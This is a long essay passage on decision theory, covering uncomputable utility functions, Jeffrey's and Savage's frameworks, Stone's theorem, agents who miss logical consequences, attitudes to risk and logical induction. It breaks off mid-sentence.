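Suppose an agent can press a button on any day she likes. Pressing it at least once is worth 10, however long she waits first, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a complete history as an infinite string of digits, with 1 for each day she presses the button and 0 for each day she doesn't.

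A program computes this utility function if, given any history and any margin of error, it prints a number within that margin of the right answer and stops. No program can do this. Suppose one could, and we give it the history with no presses and a margin of 1. It prints a number between −11 and −9 and stops after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Now we give it the same margin and a history in which the first press is on day 1,001. It reads the same thousand digits and prints the same number, but the right answer is 10.

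A faster program would have the same problem. In general, a computable utility function can't depend much on details that appear only very late in a history. Including the agent's own source code in the history wouldn't solve this, because there is no general way to tell from a program's code whether it will ever do a certain thing.

But an agent can have this preference without evaluating a whole history. She needs a probability that she will ever press the button, and a way to update it. Suppose she starts with probability 1/2 for never pressing, 1/4 for first pressing on day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on, halving each day. Three days without a press rule out possibilities with a total probability of 7/16, leaving 1/2 for never and 1/16 for all later days. The probability of never pressing is then (1/2) / (9/16) = 8/9, and her expected utility is 8/9 × (−10) + 1/9 × 10, or about −7.8.

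| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 4/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 8/9 | −7.8 |

Each number takes a few lines of arithmetic, although the utility function behind them is uncomputable. The agent would press immediately, since pressing is worth 10. Demski offers the example only to show that such preferences can be updated coherently. He prefers agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. If delay had some real benefit, these agents might wait forever while expecting to stop waiting. He points out that this expectation would be coherent but wrong.

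### Whether expectations are easier to compute

In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and she doubts that their expectations are usually as easy to compute as in Demski's example. She would rather understand computable utility functions thoroughly before generalising.

Her counterexample changes only the probabilities. At the beginning of time, someone picks a computer program at random, and a device presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. One can calculate the probability of a press on any particular day by running each short enough program for that many steps. But the probability p that the device ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, which is known as Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this number to arbitrary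 precision. The expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, so no program can compute that either.

So evaluating propositions instead of worlds doesn't guarantee computable values. Demski's example works because its daily probabilities have a simple sum. In Kosoy's example, the agent could choose a computable probability for "the device presses the button on some day" that differs from the sum of the daily probabilities. Jeffrey's averaging formula permits this because it combines only finitely many propositions at a time, and Demski suggests in the discussion that no agent could check infinitely many. But Bolker's continuity condition rules this out, so the agent has to give up either continuity or computability.

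The commenter zulupineapple thought Demski had made the button case difficult by choosing the wrong worlds. If the agent cares only whether she ever presses the button, there are two outcomes, and a utility function with two values is trivially computable. All the difficulty is then in the probabilities, which Jeffrey's agent needs too. Demski replied that the agent sees only whether she has pressed the button so far, so two outcomes are too few to describe her observations. This reply is weak against someone who uses Savage's scheme, because that scheme can combine infinitely many states with two consequences.

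Demski's better reply was to add a small daily reward that depends on that day's events. The agent still cares most about pressing the button eventually, but among histories in which she presses it, she prefers those with larger rewards. Two outcomes no longer cover everything she cares about, and the utility function is uncomputable for the same reason as before.

We can tell exactly how much detail an agent's preferences require. Samet and Schmeidler's (2022) *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* describes a researcher, Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal. She cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. She may hope that Alice handles the paper instead of Bob, but only because Alice is more likely to accept it. "The journal accepts the paper" is a consequence because adding further detail, such as who handled it, doesn't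 change its desirability. "Alice handles the paper" isn't one, because learning the journal's decision would change its desirability. We can therefore identify Eve's consequences from her ranking of propositions, whereas Savage has to assume them. In the original button case, this test gives zulupineapple's two outcomes.

Zulupineapple also suggested that utility functions might be equivalent to Jeffrey's theory or more general. Demski denied that they are more general, because anyone with probabilities and utilities for worlds can get desirabilities for propositions by averaging the utilities, weighted by probability. He had heard that one can also derive a utility function over worlds from desirabilities, but hadn't found the construction, which depends on a theorem that Marshall Stone published in 1936.

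### Worlds built from propositions

The sentences "it rains" and "I take the umbrella" can each be true or false, so there are four combinations, which we can treat as points. Any proposition built from the two sentences with "and", "or" and "not" corresponds to a set of these points. "It rains" covers two of them, and "it rains or I take the umbrella" covers three. There are sixteen such sets, including the empty set for a contradiction.

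The desirabilities also come from the points. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4, the agent is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it whatever the weather, and the utilities are those from the umbrella table. Rain with the umbrella and rain without it each have probability 0.2, and their utilities are 7 and 0. "It rains" therefore has desirability (0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 3.5. A utility function over the four points is the desirability of the four most specific propositions.

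Bolker's algebra has no most specific propositions, but Stone's theorem still supplies points. Each point is a set of propositions, called an ultrafilter, that meets three conditions:

- for every proposition, it contains either the proposition or its negation, but not both;
- if it contains two propositions, it contains their conjunction;
- if it contains a proposition, it contains everything in the algebra that follows from it.

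An ultrafilter thus assigns a truth value to every proposition in the algebra, and does so consistently. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras*, describe it as essentially a probability function whose only values are 0 and 1. Ramsey's worlds were ultrafilters. Stone's theorem is that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as an algebra of sets whose points are ultrafilters. This is the strongest objection to the claim that Jeffrey's theory does without worlds, because anyone who supplies the propositions has already supplied the points.

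Some of these points are strange. One example comes from the algebra that contains "I never press the button", "I first press it on day n" for each n, and all finite Boolean combinations of these. It has a point for each day, a point for never pressing, and one more point at which the agent does press the button, but not on day 1, day 2 or any other day. This point exists because an ultrafilter only requires every finite set of its statements to be consistent, and the agent can press the button without first pressing it on any of finitely many given days. If her probability of ever pressing is greater than the sum of her probabilities for the individual days, the difference is the probability of this extra point.

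In other algebras, the original points need additional structure to represent probabilities. *Measure and integration on Boolean algebras of regular open subsets* (Pivato and Vergopoulos, 2017) studies algebras that ignore the boundaries between regions, so "longer than a metre" and "shorter than a metre" together count as covering every possible length. To represent probabilities on such an algebra with the original points, one must also specify how neighbouring regions share the probability of their common boundary.

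Arithmetic shows how far out of reach the points can be. Let the propositions be arithmetical sentences, and count two sentences as the same proposition if the Peano axioms prove them equivalent. Each point is then a complete consistent extension of the axioms, which labels every sentence true or false without contradicting them. No program can produce even one of these:

1. Suppose a program did label every sentence in this way. Using the same kind of self-reference as in Löb's theorem, we can write a sentence R that is equivalent to "the program labels R false".
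2. If the program labels R false, the axioms prove that it does, because they can verify any computation that finishes. They therefore prove R, and the label contradicts them.
3. If the program labels R true, the axioms prove that it doesn't label R false. They therefore refute R, and the label contradicts them again.

An agent might have a computable rule for valuing a possible world if someone could give her one, but she could never produce a world herself. She can still write down a sentence of arithmetic and give it a probability and a desirability.

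### Recovering a utility function over points

With finitely many points, the utility of a point is the ratio v/P for its most specific proposition, where P is the agent's probability and v is the other function in Bolker's theorem. With infinitely many points, a single point may have probability zero, so the ratio is undefined. Samet and Schmeidler define the utility instead as the derivative of v with respect to P, meaning a function u on points for which

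v(A) = ∫_A u dP

for every proposition A. The desirability of A is then the average of u over the points where A is true. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a set of slides for a symposium in honour of Jeffrey, treats this as the canonical example of his theory.

Such a function exists if P and v meet these conditions:

- both add up over any finite number of incompatible propositions;
- v is bounded, so the gains and losses in the different parts of the algebra have a finite total size;
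- v is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that the total size of the gains and losses within a proposition must be as small as we like whenever its probability is small enough.

Bouzar (1999), in *A Note on the Lebesgue–Darst Decomposition Theorem*, explains how to get from finite sums to the infinite ones that integration needs. Stone's points form a compact space, so a proposition can't be divided into infinitely many incompatible propositions that together cover all its points. Finite additivity therefore implies countable additivity on this space, and P and v extend to the larger collection of sets that integration requires. The Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, then gives u, which is unique except on sets of points with probability zero.

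Absolute continuity can fail even for an agent who follows Jeffrey's formula. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. An agent gives "the first n tosses are all heads" probability 1/2ⁿ and desirability 2ⁿ, and gives desirability 0 to anything that implies a tail. These assignments satisfy the formula because each toss after a run of heads splits the probability in half, and desirability doubles on heads and drops to 0 on tails. But v is 1 for "the first n tosses are all heads" however large n is, so all the value belongs to the endless run of heads, which has probability zero. A utility function would therefore have to be 0 almost everywhere and average 0, but the agent's desirability for a tautology is 1.

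Bouzar proves that any bounded v divides uniquely into an absolutely continuous part and a singular part, which is concentrated where P is vanishingly small. A utility function can represent only the first part, and the coin-tossing agent's v is entirely singular. Bolker's axioms exclude her, though, because her v violates continuity. As n increases, the desirability of "the first toss is tails, or the first n are all heads" rises towards 2, even though the proposition approaches "the first toss is tails", which has desirability 0. An agent who satisfies all of Bolker's axioms therefore has a utility function over Stone's points.

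Her preferences may not determine which one, because they may not determine her probabilities. Samet and Schmeidler show that, among the possible answers, those with probabilities more favorable to Eve's paper have a smaller utility gain from revision to acceptance, relative to the gain from rejection to revision.

### What remains of the case against worlds

Demski's argument therefore doesn't show that Jeffrey's agents lack utility functions over worlds. He later conceded in a comment on the post that he had set up a "false dichotomy" to make three points. An agent can have beliefs about events without first having worlds, she can value events without first having worlds too, and an uncomputable utility function is less strange if we derive it from her expectations. All three points are compatible with Stone's theorem.

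The two approaches do differ computationally. An agent can store a proposition such as "I press the button this week", but she usually can't store an infinite history or a complete extension of arithmetic. One commenter replied that we can use a function without imagining each of its arguments, as we do with x². That is true if the rule is short and its average is easy to find, and then the choice of formalism may not matter much. In harder cases, an agent needs a way to estimate the value of a proposition directly. Jeffrey's theory allows for this, but Kosoy's example shows that it doesn't guarantee she can find the value exactly.

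The dispute about which comes first in explanation is harder to settle, because the averaging formula can be read in either direction. Stone's points give little support to the view that worlds come first. The four points in the umbrella case don't specify how many hairs Caesar had, and if we add a sentence about his hair, each point divides into two. They are complete only relative to the propositions we started with, so by the usual definition they are still situations. The first tenet requires worlds that are complete regardless of what the agent can think about, and we would need a separate argument to show that her values depend on such worlds.

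People also seem to evaluate propositions without first evaluating possible worlds. Eve can divide "Alice handles the paper" into acceptance, revision and rejection, estimate how good and how likely each is, and stop there because further detail makes no difference to her. A defender of possible worlds can say that her estimates are correct only if they match the average over all the ways things might turn out. But that would be a standard for judging her estimates, and she could make them without having a value for any complete world.

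Stone's theorem is less useful for Nesov's proposal. In Newcomb's problem, the full theory refutes "the agent takes both boxes", so this proposition is false in every complete consistent world, even though it is one of the two options that Nesov's agent compares.

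## Agents who miss logical consequences

People often take seriously a claim that is true in no consistent world, just as Nesov's agent considers the option it won't choose. Suppose a woman is offered a bet that costs 40 and pays 100 if 1,001 is prime. She checks that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Just over half of the numbers near 1,001 that pass these checks are prime, so she buys the bet. But 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so the bet pays nothing in any consistent world.

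Savage's theory cannot represent an agent who prefers a bet that 1,001 is prime to no bet, just as it cannot represent doubt about a remote digit of pi. The bet pays nothing in any possible world, so in Savage's theory it is the same act as not betting, and nobody can prefer an act to itself. Jeffrey's theory has the same problem if propositions are sets of worlds, because "1,001 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 5" are then both the empty set. Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, traces the problem to the models of belief that decision theorists use, which assume logical omniscience.

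A ranking of sentences can represent an agent who misses logical consequences. "1,001 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 5" are different sentences, so she can value a bet on the first at 40 and a bet on the second at nothing. But this allows too much, since the ranking could also put "it rains and I get wet" far above "I get wet and it rains". Anyone who wants to limit preference to the consequences an agent recognises has to say which ones those are. Several economists and logicians have tried to work this out from the agent's choices.

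### Impossible worlds

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1975 that a theory of belief based on worlds must either make people logically omniscient or include worlds that are logically impossible. The economist Barton Lipman includes impossible worlds in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999).

Lipman sees several problems with adding impossible worlds to Savage's table, though it would be the simplest approach. Someone who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would need at least 100,000 worlds, only one of them possible, and would have to rank every function from those worlds to outcomes. Savage's theory also requires sensible preferences given any event, but it is hard to know what to prefer after learning that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A. Savage suspected in 1967 that dropping logical omniscience would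 lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

Lipman starts with the possible worlds and derives the impossible ones from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a raffle drum contains two balls, numbered 1,001 and 1,011, and a woman has a ticket that pays 100 if 1,001 is drawn. If someone tells her that the winning number is 1,001, she won't sell the ticket for less than 100. If someone tells her that the winning number is 7 × 11 × 13, and she doesn't multiply it out, she may sell the ticket for 50.

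Lipman's theory starts with pieces of information (like these two announcements), a rule for which combinations of them are consistent, and the agent's ranking of acts after she receives each consistent combination. Acts are functions from possible worlds to payments, as in Savage. Lipman proves that if a single probability distribution over possible worlds and a single utility function explain all the rankings, then logically equivalent information always produces the same ranking. The ticket holder's rankings violate this, so Lipman adds a world in which "the number is 7 × 11 × 13" is true and "the number is 1,001" is false, and chooses its probability and the ticket's payoff there to fit her rankings.

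The next theorem identifies when suitable impossible worlds exist. Say that one set of information *tells* the agent another if the second really follows from the first and adding it wouldn't change her ranking. The worlds exist exactly when two conditions hold:

- if I tells her J, and J tells her K, then I tells her K;
- I tells her J whenever it tells her each item in J separately, and only then.

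If a utility scale also fits each ranking, and either of two further technical assumptions holds, she acts as though she maximised expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

The first condition excludes a common way of missing consequences. Suppose the woman has time for only one step of reasoning. She can get from "the number is 1,001" to "the number is 10³ + 1³", and from that she could get to "the number is divisible by 11", since a³ + b³ is always divisible by a + b. But she can't get from the first to the last. The second condition excludes someone who draws two conclusions separately and would learn more if she heard them together. Lipman acknowledges both limits. They are serious because proofs chain steps and combine premises, so an agent who stops partway through a proof will often violate these conditions.

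Lipman's formal theory doesn't cover the bet on 1,001 either. Acts are still functions on possible worlds, so the bet is the same act as no bet, and the woman's ignorance can affect only how she responds to information. Lipman suggests that later work could define acts on pieces of information instead.

Lipman argues that impossible worlds are no more ad hoc than utilities and probabilities, because all three represent the agent's preferences. In *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman adds that logicians have proposed many nonstandard logics for agents who miss logical consequences and none is obviously right, which is a reason to derive the logic from preferences too. This is a good defense if the aim is to describe someone, but it doesn't help the ticket holder decide what price to accept, because her impossible worlds can be derived only once her preferences are known. Even then, her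 preferences don't determine a unique set of impossible worlds.

### Acts as descriptions

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) makes descriptions the objects of choice. Its primitives are yes-or-no sentences called tests, simple acts such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and longer acts of the form "if t then a, else b". The agent ranks these acts and takes a list of axioms for granted. The paper derives the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities instead of assuming them.

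The bet that 1,001 is prime becomes "if 1,001 is prime then receive 100, else receive nothing". If "1,001 is prime" is a basic test and none of the agent's axioms settles it, the bet differs from receiving nothing, and she can sensibly pay for it.

The main axiom, cancellation, concerns two lists of acts that lead to the same simple acts, the same number of times, however the tests turn out. For example, one list might contain "if t then a, else b" and "if t then b, else a", and the other just a and b. Each list yields one a and one b whether or not t is true. If the agent likes the first conditional act at least as much as a, she must like b at least as much as the second conditional act. Otherwise she would prefer the first list item by item, although both lists yield the same simple acts.

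Blume and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies a slightly stronger form of cancellation if and only if some set of states and outcomes, with suitable probabilities and utilities, represents it as maximising expected utility. If the agent can compare every pair of acts, one probability function and one utility function are enough. These functions are far from unique. In the simplest example, any probability above one half works. Blume and colleagues also caution that we can sensibly speak of the agent's beliefs and desires here only if there is an independent reason for the choice of outcomes.

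In this theory, the agent is indifferent between acts that are equivalent given her axioms, so if wording affects her choices, it is because she lacks some axioms. Blume and colleagues apply the theory to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 patients, 90 survive surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 survive radiation and 22 are alive after five years. A second group read the same figures stated as deaths. Only 18% of the first group preferred radiation, but 44% of the second did.

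This account assumes that people lack the axiom that 90 of 100 living is the same as 10 of 100 dying, which is hard to believe of many adults. They may instead have failed to apply it, or they may have seen the equivalence and still found ten deaths more alarming. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and only failing to apply the axiom involves missing a logical consequence. Lipman mentions wording effects that remain when people see the equivalence, but sets them aside.

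The basic version of the theory assumes that people recognise every equivalence that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Few people would see at once that "it is false that either neither A nor C holds or neither B nor C holds" means "A and B both hold, or C does". Blume and colleagues remove the assumption by giving each test on a finite list its own truth value, so that a sentence and its negation can both be true in the same state. The theorems still hold, but fewer lists match, so cancellation constrains the agent less.

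"Buy 100 shares of IBM" has no internal structure in this language. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) replace such acts with do(φ), which means making the sentence φ true. "Make the minimum wage $15" describes a situation only partly, and the agent fills in the rest, such as whether businesses close. Bjorndahl and Halpern use her ranking of acts to derive a set of states that also serve as outcomes, along with probabilities, utilities and a selection function. For each state, the selection function picks the closest state in which φ is true.

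Besides cancellation, their theorem needs three axioms:

- making something true when it already holds is as good as doing nothing;
- given a full description of the circumstances, the agent treats a vague act as equivalent to one of its more precise versions;
- the resulting order of closeness is transitive.

Any complete ranking that satisfies these conditions has such a representation. Two people with the same beliefs and values can therefore disagree about the minimum wage because they fill in the description differently. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the result to series of acts.

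However, this theory uses classical logic, and its axiom about vague acts implies that the agent is indifferent between logically equivalent descriptions. Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that people may react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15 an hour" and "every employer pays at least $15 an hour". Their theory allows this only if the two sentences aren't logically equivalent in the agent's language. The theory is better at explaining how people deal with incomplete descriptions than how they miss logical consequences.

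### Subjective implication

Lipman's agent can miss a real consequence but can't see one that isn't there. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, allow both mistakes. They start with a set of sentences, which need no logical structure, and the agent's ranking of bets. Each bet lists one or more sentences and pays a fixed amount if any of them is true. For this agent, φ implies ψ if, for every list Γ of other sentences,

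bet on Γ and ψ ~ bet on Γ, ψ and φ

where ~ means that she is indifferent. Adding φ is worth nothing to her if she thinks ψ is true whenever φ is. For someone who has factored 1,001, adding "1,001 is prime" never improves a bet, so the sentence implies everything, as a contradiction should. For the woman who paid 40, it improves a bet on "2 + 2 = 5", so she doesn't see it as a contradiction.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if the agent's ranking is reflexive and transitive, there is a set of states such that she thinks φ implies ψ if and only if ψ is true in every state where φ is true. The proof resembles that of Stone's theorem but uses her own implications instead of the laws of logic. There is always a largest such set. If her implications sort the lists of sentences into finitely many groups, there is also a smallest, and any set between the two works too. Further theorems show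 how to tell from her bets whether she misunderstands "and", "or" or "not".

This helps with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, a former student activist, and 85% thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or took "and" to mean "or". One could test this by adding "bank teller" to a bet on "bank teller and feminist", which improves the bet under the first reading but not under the second.

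Misreadings like the first can also make a worse offer look acceptable. Suppose one offer pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she isn't. Another pays 3 if she is a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist, and 1 if she isn't a bank teller. The first always pays 1 more. But someone who reads "bank teller" as excluding feminists sees this:

| Linda is | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
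| a bank teller only | 4 | 3 |
| a bank teller and a feminist | 2 | 3 or 1 |
| not a bank teller at all | 2 | 1 |

In the middle row, two of the second offer's conditions seem to hold at once. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume that she firmly prefers an offer only if its worst reading has a higher expected payoff than the other's best reading. If she gives the middle row a probability of at least one half, she doesn't firmly prefer the first offer.

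Economists call reasoning about what would be true in each case "contingent thinking". *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews experiments in which people fail at it. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin discuss a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. The correct answer is red or blue with equal probability, and the subject sees a signal that is right two thirds of the time. She and two computers that know the answer then vote. If the answer is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and otherwise red. She wins $20 if the majority is right.

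A subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the answer is blue. She should therefore always vote blue, but about 80% of subjects didn't vote strategically even after 40 rounds. On Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's account, these subjects don't connect "my vote decides" with "the computers disagree". After a red signal, they consider red twice as likely as blue, even in the cases where their vote decides. More subjects vote correctly when they see the computers' votes first, because seeing a split rules out the states in which the answer is red.

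Seeing the votes removes states. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin distinguish this from realising an implication, which can happen without new information about the world. When the ticket holder multiplies 7 × 11 × 13, she learns nothing about the drum, but "the number is 1,001" becomes true for her in states where it wasn't before. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that removing states preserves every implication an agent already saw and her understanding of "and", "or" and "not". Realising an implication also preserves earlier implications, but it can disturb her understanding of "and".

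*Preference over Logical Consequences Instead of Possible Worlds* presents this theorem as an explanation of why people reason better with less uncertainty, but the theorem shows only that learning an event can't make an agent break a logical rule she followed before. It doesn't directly cover an experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*. Subjects chose a price to offer a firm that might have a low or a high value. They were much more likely to use dominant strategies, which are best whatever the value, when the price went to two firms, one of each value. The two-firm problem had no uncertain states to begin with, so subjects didn't learn an event that ruled one out.

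### Whether preference should respect equivalence

If preference must respect logical equivalence, the woman has to value the bet on 1,001 at nothing before she does any arithmetic, as an ideal reasoner who never needs to calculate would. If preference need not respect it, her choices depend on wording, which other people can exploit.

Suppose an agent thinks 7 × 11 × 13 has a 20% chance of being 1,001, a 20% chance of being 1,011, and a 60% chance of being some other number. Before the draw, she values a ticket that pays 100 if "7 × 11 × 13" comes up at 20, and a ticket that pays the same if "1,001" comes up at 50. A trader buys the first from her for 21 and sells her the second for 49. Because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, her new ticket wins exactly when the old one would have, and she is 28 poorer. The trader only needs to be able to multiply and doesn't need any information about which ball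 will come up.

A defender of logical equivalence can add that the agent would regret the trade as soon as she saw the multiplication, whichever ball came up. She would treat the difference in price as a mistake, not a matter of taste. That is a good reason to use logical equivalence as a standard for correcting preferences, but it doesn't settle what she should do before she has calculated. Savage himself thought it wasteful to compute a remote digit of pi for a bet if the computation cost more than the prize.

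Refusing all such bets is costly too. Between 900 and 1,100, 54 numbers aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 30 of them are prime. If she paid 40 for a bet on each, with each prime paying 100, she would spend 2,160 and win 3,000, even though 24 of the bets couldn't pay. She loses if the seller offers her only the composite numbers, but people who bet on horses against better-informed bookmakers lose in the same way. Unlike a bet on a composite number, a bet on a losing horse could have paid, but that difference matters little to someone who can't yet tell which numbers are prime.

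A more moderate requirement is that an agent respect the equivalences she recognises and revise her preferences when she recognises more. Blume and colleagues' theory includes the first part, because the agent is indifferent between acts that her own axioms make equivalent. They take no position on whether the remaining wording effects are irrational, but they offer a way to measure them, which is to add up the probability of all the states in which the agent thinks one description is true and the other false. If the ticket holder thinks the draw is independent of the multiplication, the total is 0.5 for "1,001 comes up" and "7 × 11 × 13 comes up".

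Jeffrey's theory can accommodate this requirement. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defines austerity as excluding only what the agent considers impossible, so "1,001 is prime" can stay in her ranking until she finds the factors. One would group the sentences she recognises as equivalent and apply the averaging formula to the groups as before. But the groups must form a Boolean algebra, so she still has to recognise every equivalence that depends only on "and", "or" and "not".

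Nesov's agent also acts only on consequences it has recognised, and it can act differently on two definitions of the same value. But it would never pay 40 for the bet on 1,001. If it finds the factors, it proves that buying the bet loses 40. If its search ends too soon, it has no proved result for buying, so it declines, and would do so even at a price of 1. If its search were too short to settle any of the 54 numbers, it would turn down every bet and miss a profit of 840.

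## Probability and attitudes to risk

Nesov's formalism requires one exact utility for each action, so the definition of utility has to turn the odds of a lottery into a single number. Many such definitions are possible, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

### A gamble or a sure 45

The following test is not Nesov's own. An agent can have 45 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. Its axioms state the payments and the chances, and UX, the part that defines utility, could take any of these forms:

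| Definition of utility | Gamble | Sure 45 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 50 | 45 | Gamble |
| Average square root of the payment | 5 | 6.7 | Sure 45 |
| Worst possible payment | 0 | 45 | Sure 45 |

With square roots, the gamble comes to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the root of 45 is about 6.7. All three definitions let the agent prove a single utility for each action, so all are legitimate preferences in Nesov's sense. The principle can therefore express any attitude to risk that someone can define, but it gives no reason to choose one over another.

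The theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 is stricter. It measures how much someone values a result by the lotteries she would swap for it. If she is indifferent between a sure 45 and a 67% chance of 100 with 0 otherwise, the utility of 45 is 67% of the way from the utility of 0 to that of 100. The value of a lottery is then the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Ranking lotteries by their average payment fits the theory, and so does ranking them by the average square root of the payment. Ranking them by their worst payment doesn't, because an agent that did so would choose a sure 45 over even a 99.9999% chance of 100. The theory's continuity axiom requires some chance short of certainty to be good enough.

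*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) discusses the complaint that expected utility theory confuses attitudes to risk with attitudes to outcomes. In an example of Bengt Hansson's, a professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and won't swap it for an even chance of no copies or three. When a decision analyst tells him he is averse to risk, he answers that he doesn't mind risk, but a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him. Someone else might refuse the same swap because she hates gambling. In Nesov's format, the gambler's axioms would specify how much each number of copies is worth, while hers would subtract something for the uncertainty.

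The difference can also affect what people choose, as in a paradox that Maurice Allais introduced in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Average | Average, less 4 for any chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.39 | −2.61 |
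| Better odds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | −3.89 |
| Bigger prize | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed lottery, but also prefer the bigger prize to the better odds. No utilities for money can produce both preferences, because the first requires 0.01 × [u(1) − u(0)] to be more than 0.1 × [u(5) − u(1)], and the second requires it to be less. The invented definition of utility in the last column produces both.

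Lara Buchak's response is to add a risk function to the usual probabilities and utilities. If an even chance of improving on the worst result counts as only 25%, for example, the gamble between 0 and 100 is worth 25 and the agent takes the sure 45. *What is Risk Aversion?* objects that this separates attitudes to risk from everything else a person wants. The paper extends Jeffrey's theory to propositions about chances, such as "I have a 1% chance of winning nothing", and treats attitudes to risk as desires about how chances are distributed. This suits Nesov's proposal well, since a desire about chances can go into UX like any other desire.

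### Belief and caring

So far the chances have been facts about the situation. *What is Risk Aversion?* also compares a coin that someone knows is fair with one that has two heads or two tails, but she doesn't know which. Most people are equally confident of heads with either coin, but the trick coin's chance of heads is either 1 or 0. If heads pays 100, a definition based on chances gives a bet on the trick coin a utility of either 100 or 0, and Nesov's agent can't prove which.

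The standard answer is that her one half is a degree of belief, but degrees of belief have no natural place in Nesov's formalism. If UX includes them, the agent's preference changes whenever it learns something about the coin. If UX leaves them out, the agent needs a further rule for combining beliefs with values.

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* examines what the weights on possible worlds could mean before an agent has observed anything. Suppose only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. The agent knows nothing about how that world came to be real, so any weights seem arbitrary. If all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in, the agent has no reason to favour any of them, but the weights can't all be equal if there are infinitely many worlds. Treating the weights as degrees of reality is just as arbitrary.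 One could favour worlds that a short computer program can generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language.

Dai leans towards the view that all possible worlds are real and that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. The weights may still be arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

An agent that cares more about some worlds than others can look risk-averse. Suppose it can take a sure 45 or a gamble that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and it cares twice as much about the worlds where the coin lands tails. It values the gamble at 1/3 × 100, or about 33, so it takes the sure 45. If the gamble paid on tails instead, the agent would value it at about 67 and take it. An agent that averages the square roots of the payoffs, weighting heads and tails equally, would refuse both gambles. We can therefore distinguish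 the two agents by offering both gambles, but not by offering only the first.

A commenter objected that, on this view, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, and asked why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people do care about other worlds, and that if the commenter wouldn't start spending all his money on lottery tickets, he already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter answered that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which he took as evidence about the world he lived in.

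Dai's reply explains why most people won't adopt wishful weights, but it doesn't show that someone who had them would be making a mistake. The commenter's evidence doesn't show this either, because past failures count against future wishes only for someone who already gives weight to worlds where the future resembles the past. The same problem affects anyone who treats the weights as beliefs, though people usually think beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

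Caring weights fit easily into UX, because they are part of what the agent values. However, they don't help with bets on mathematics. A remote digit of pi is the same in every possible world, so no way of dividing concern among worlds gives "the digit is 7" a weight of one tenth.

### Prices for unproved statements

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements by treating the probabilities as prices. Each day, a market sets a price between 0 and 1 for a contract that pays 1 if a given statement is true. Meanwhile, a program gradually lists the theorems of some theory. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

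Some of a trader's contracts will concern statements that are still unsettled, so its holdings are valued under every labelling of statements as true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, over all days and labellings, stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains are unlimited. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

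For example, suppose the market prices "this digit of pi is 7" at 0.2 for later and later digits. A trader could sell one contract, wait for the program to settle it, and then sell another. If about one digit in ten is a 7, as seems to be the case, the trader gains 0.1 per contract on average. Its gains grow without limit, and it never has more than one unsettled contract. A market that meets the criterion can't keep overpricing these contracts, even though the trader uses no information about individual digits.

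Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute prices that meet the criterion, though far too slowly to be practical. The prices approach 1 for all provable statements and 0 for all refutable ones, and they often become accurate well before proofs are available.

The method also covers uncertain quantities. A logically uncertain variable is a definition that the theory proves to pick out exactly one number, whether or not anyone knows which. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the market's estimate on day n is

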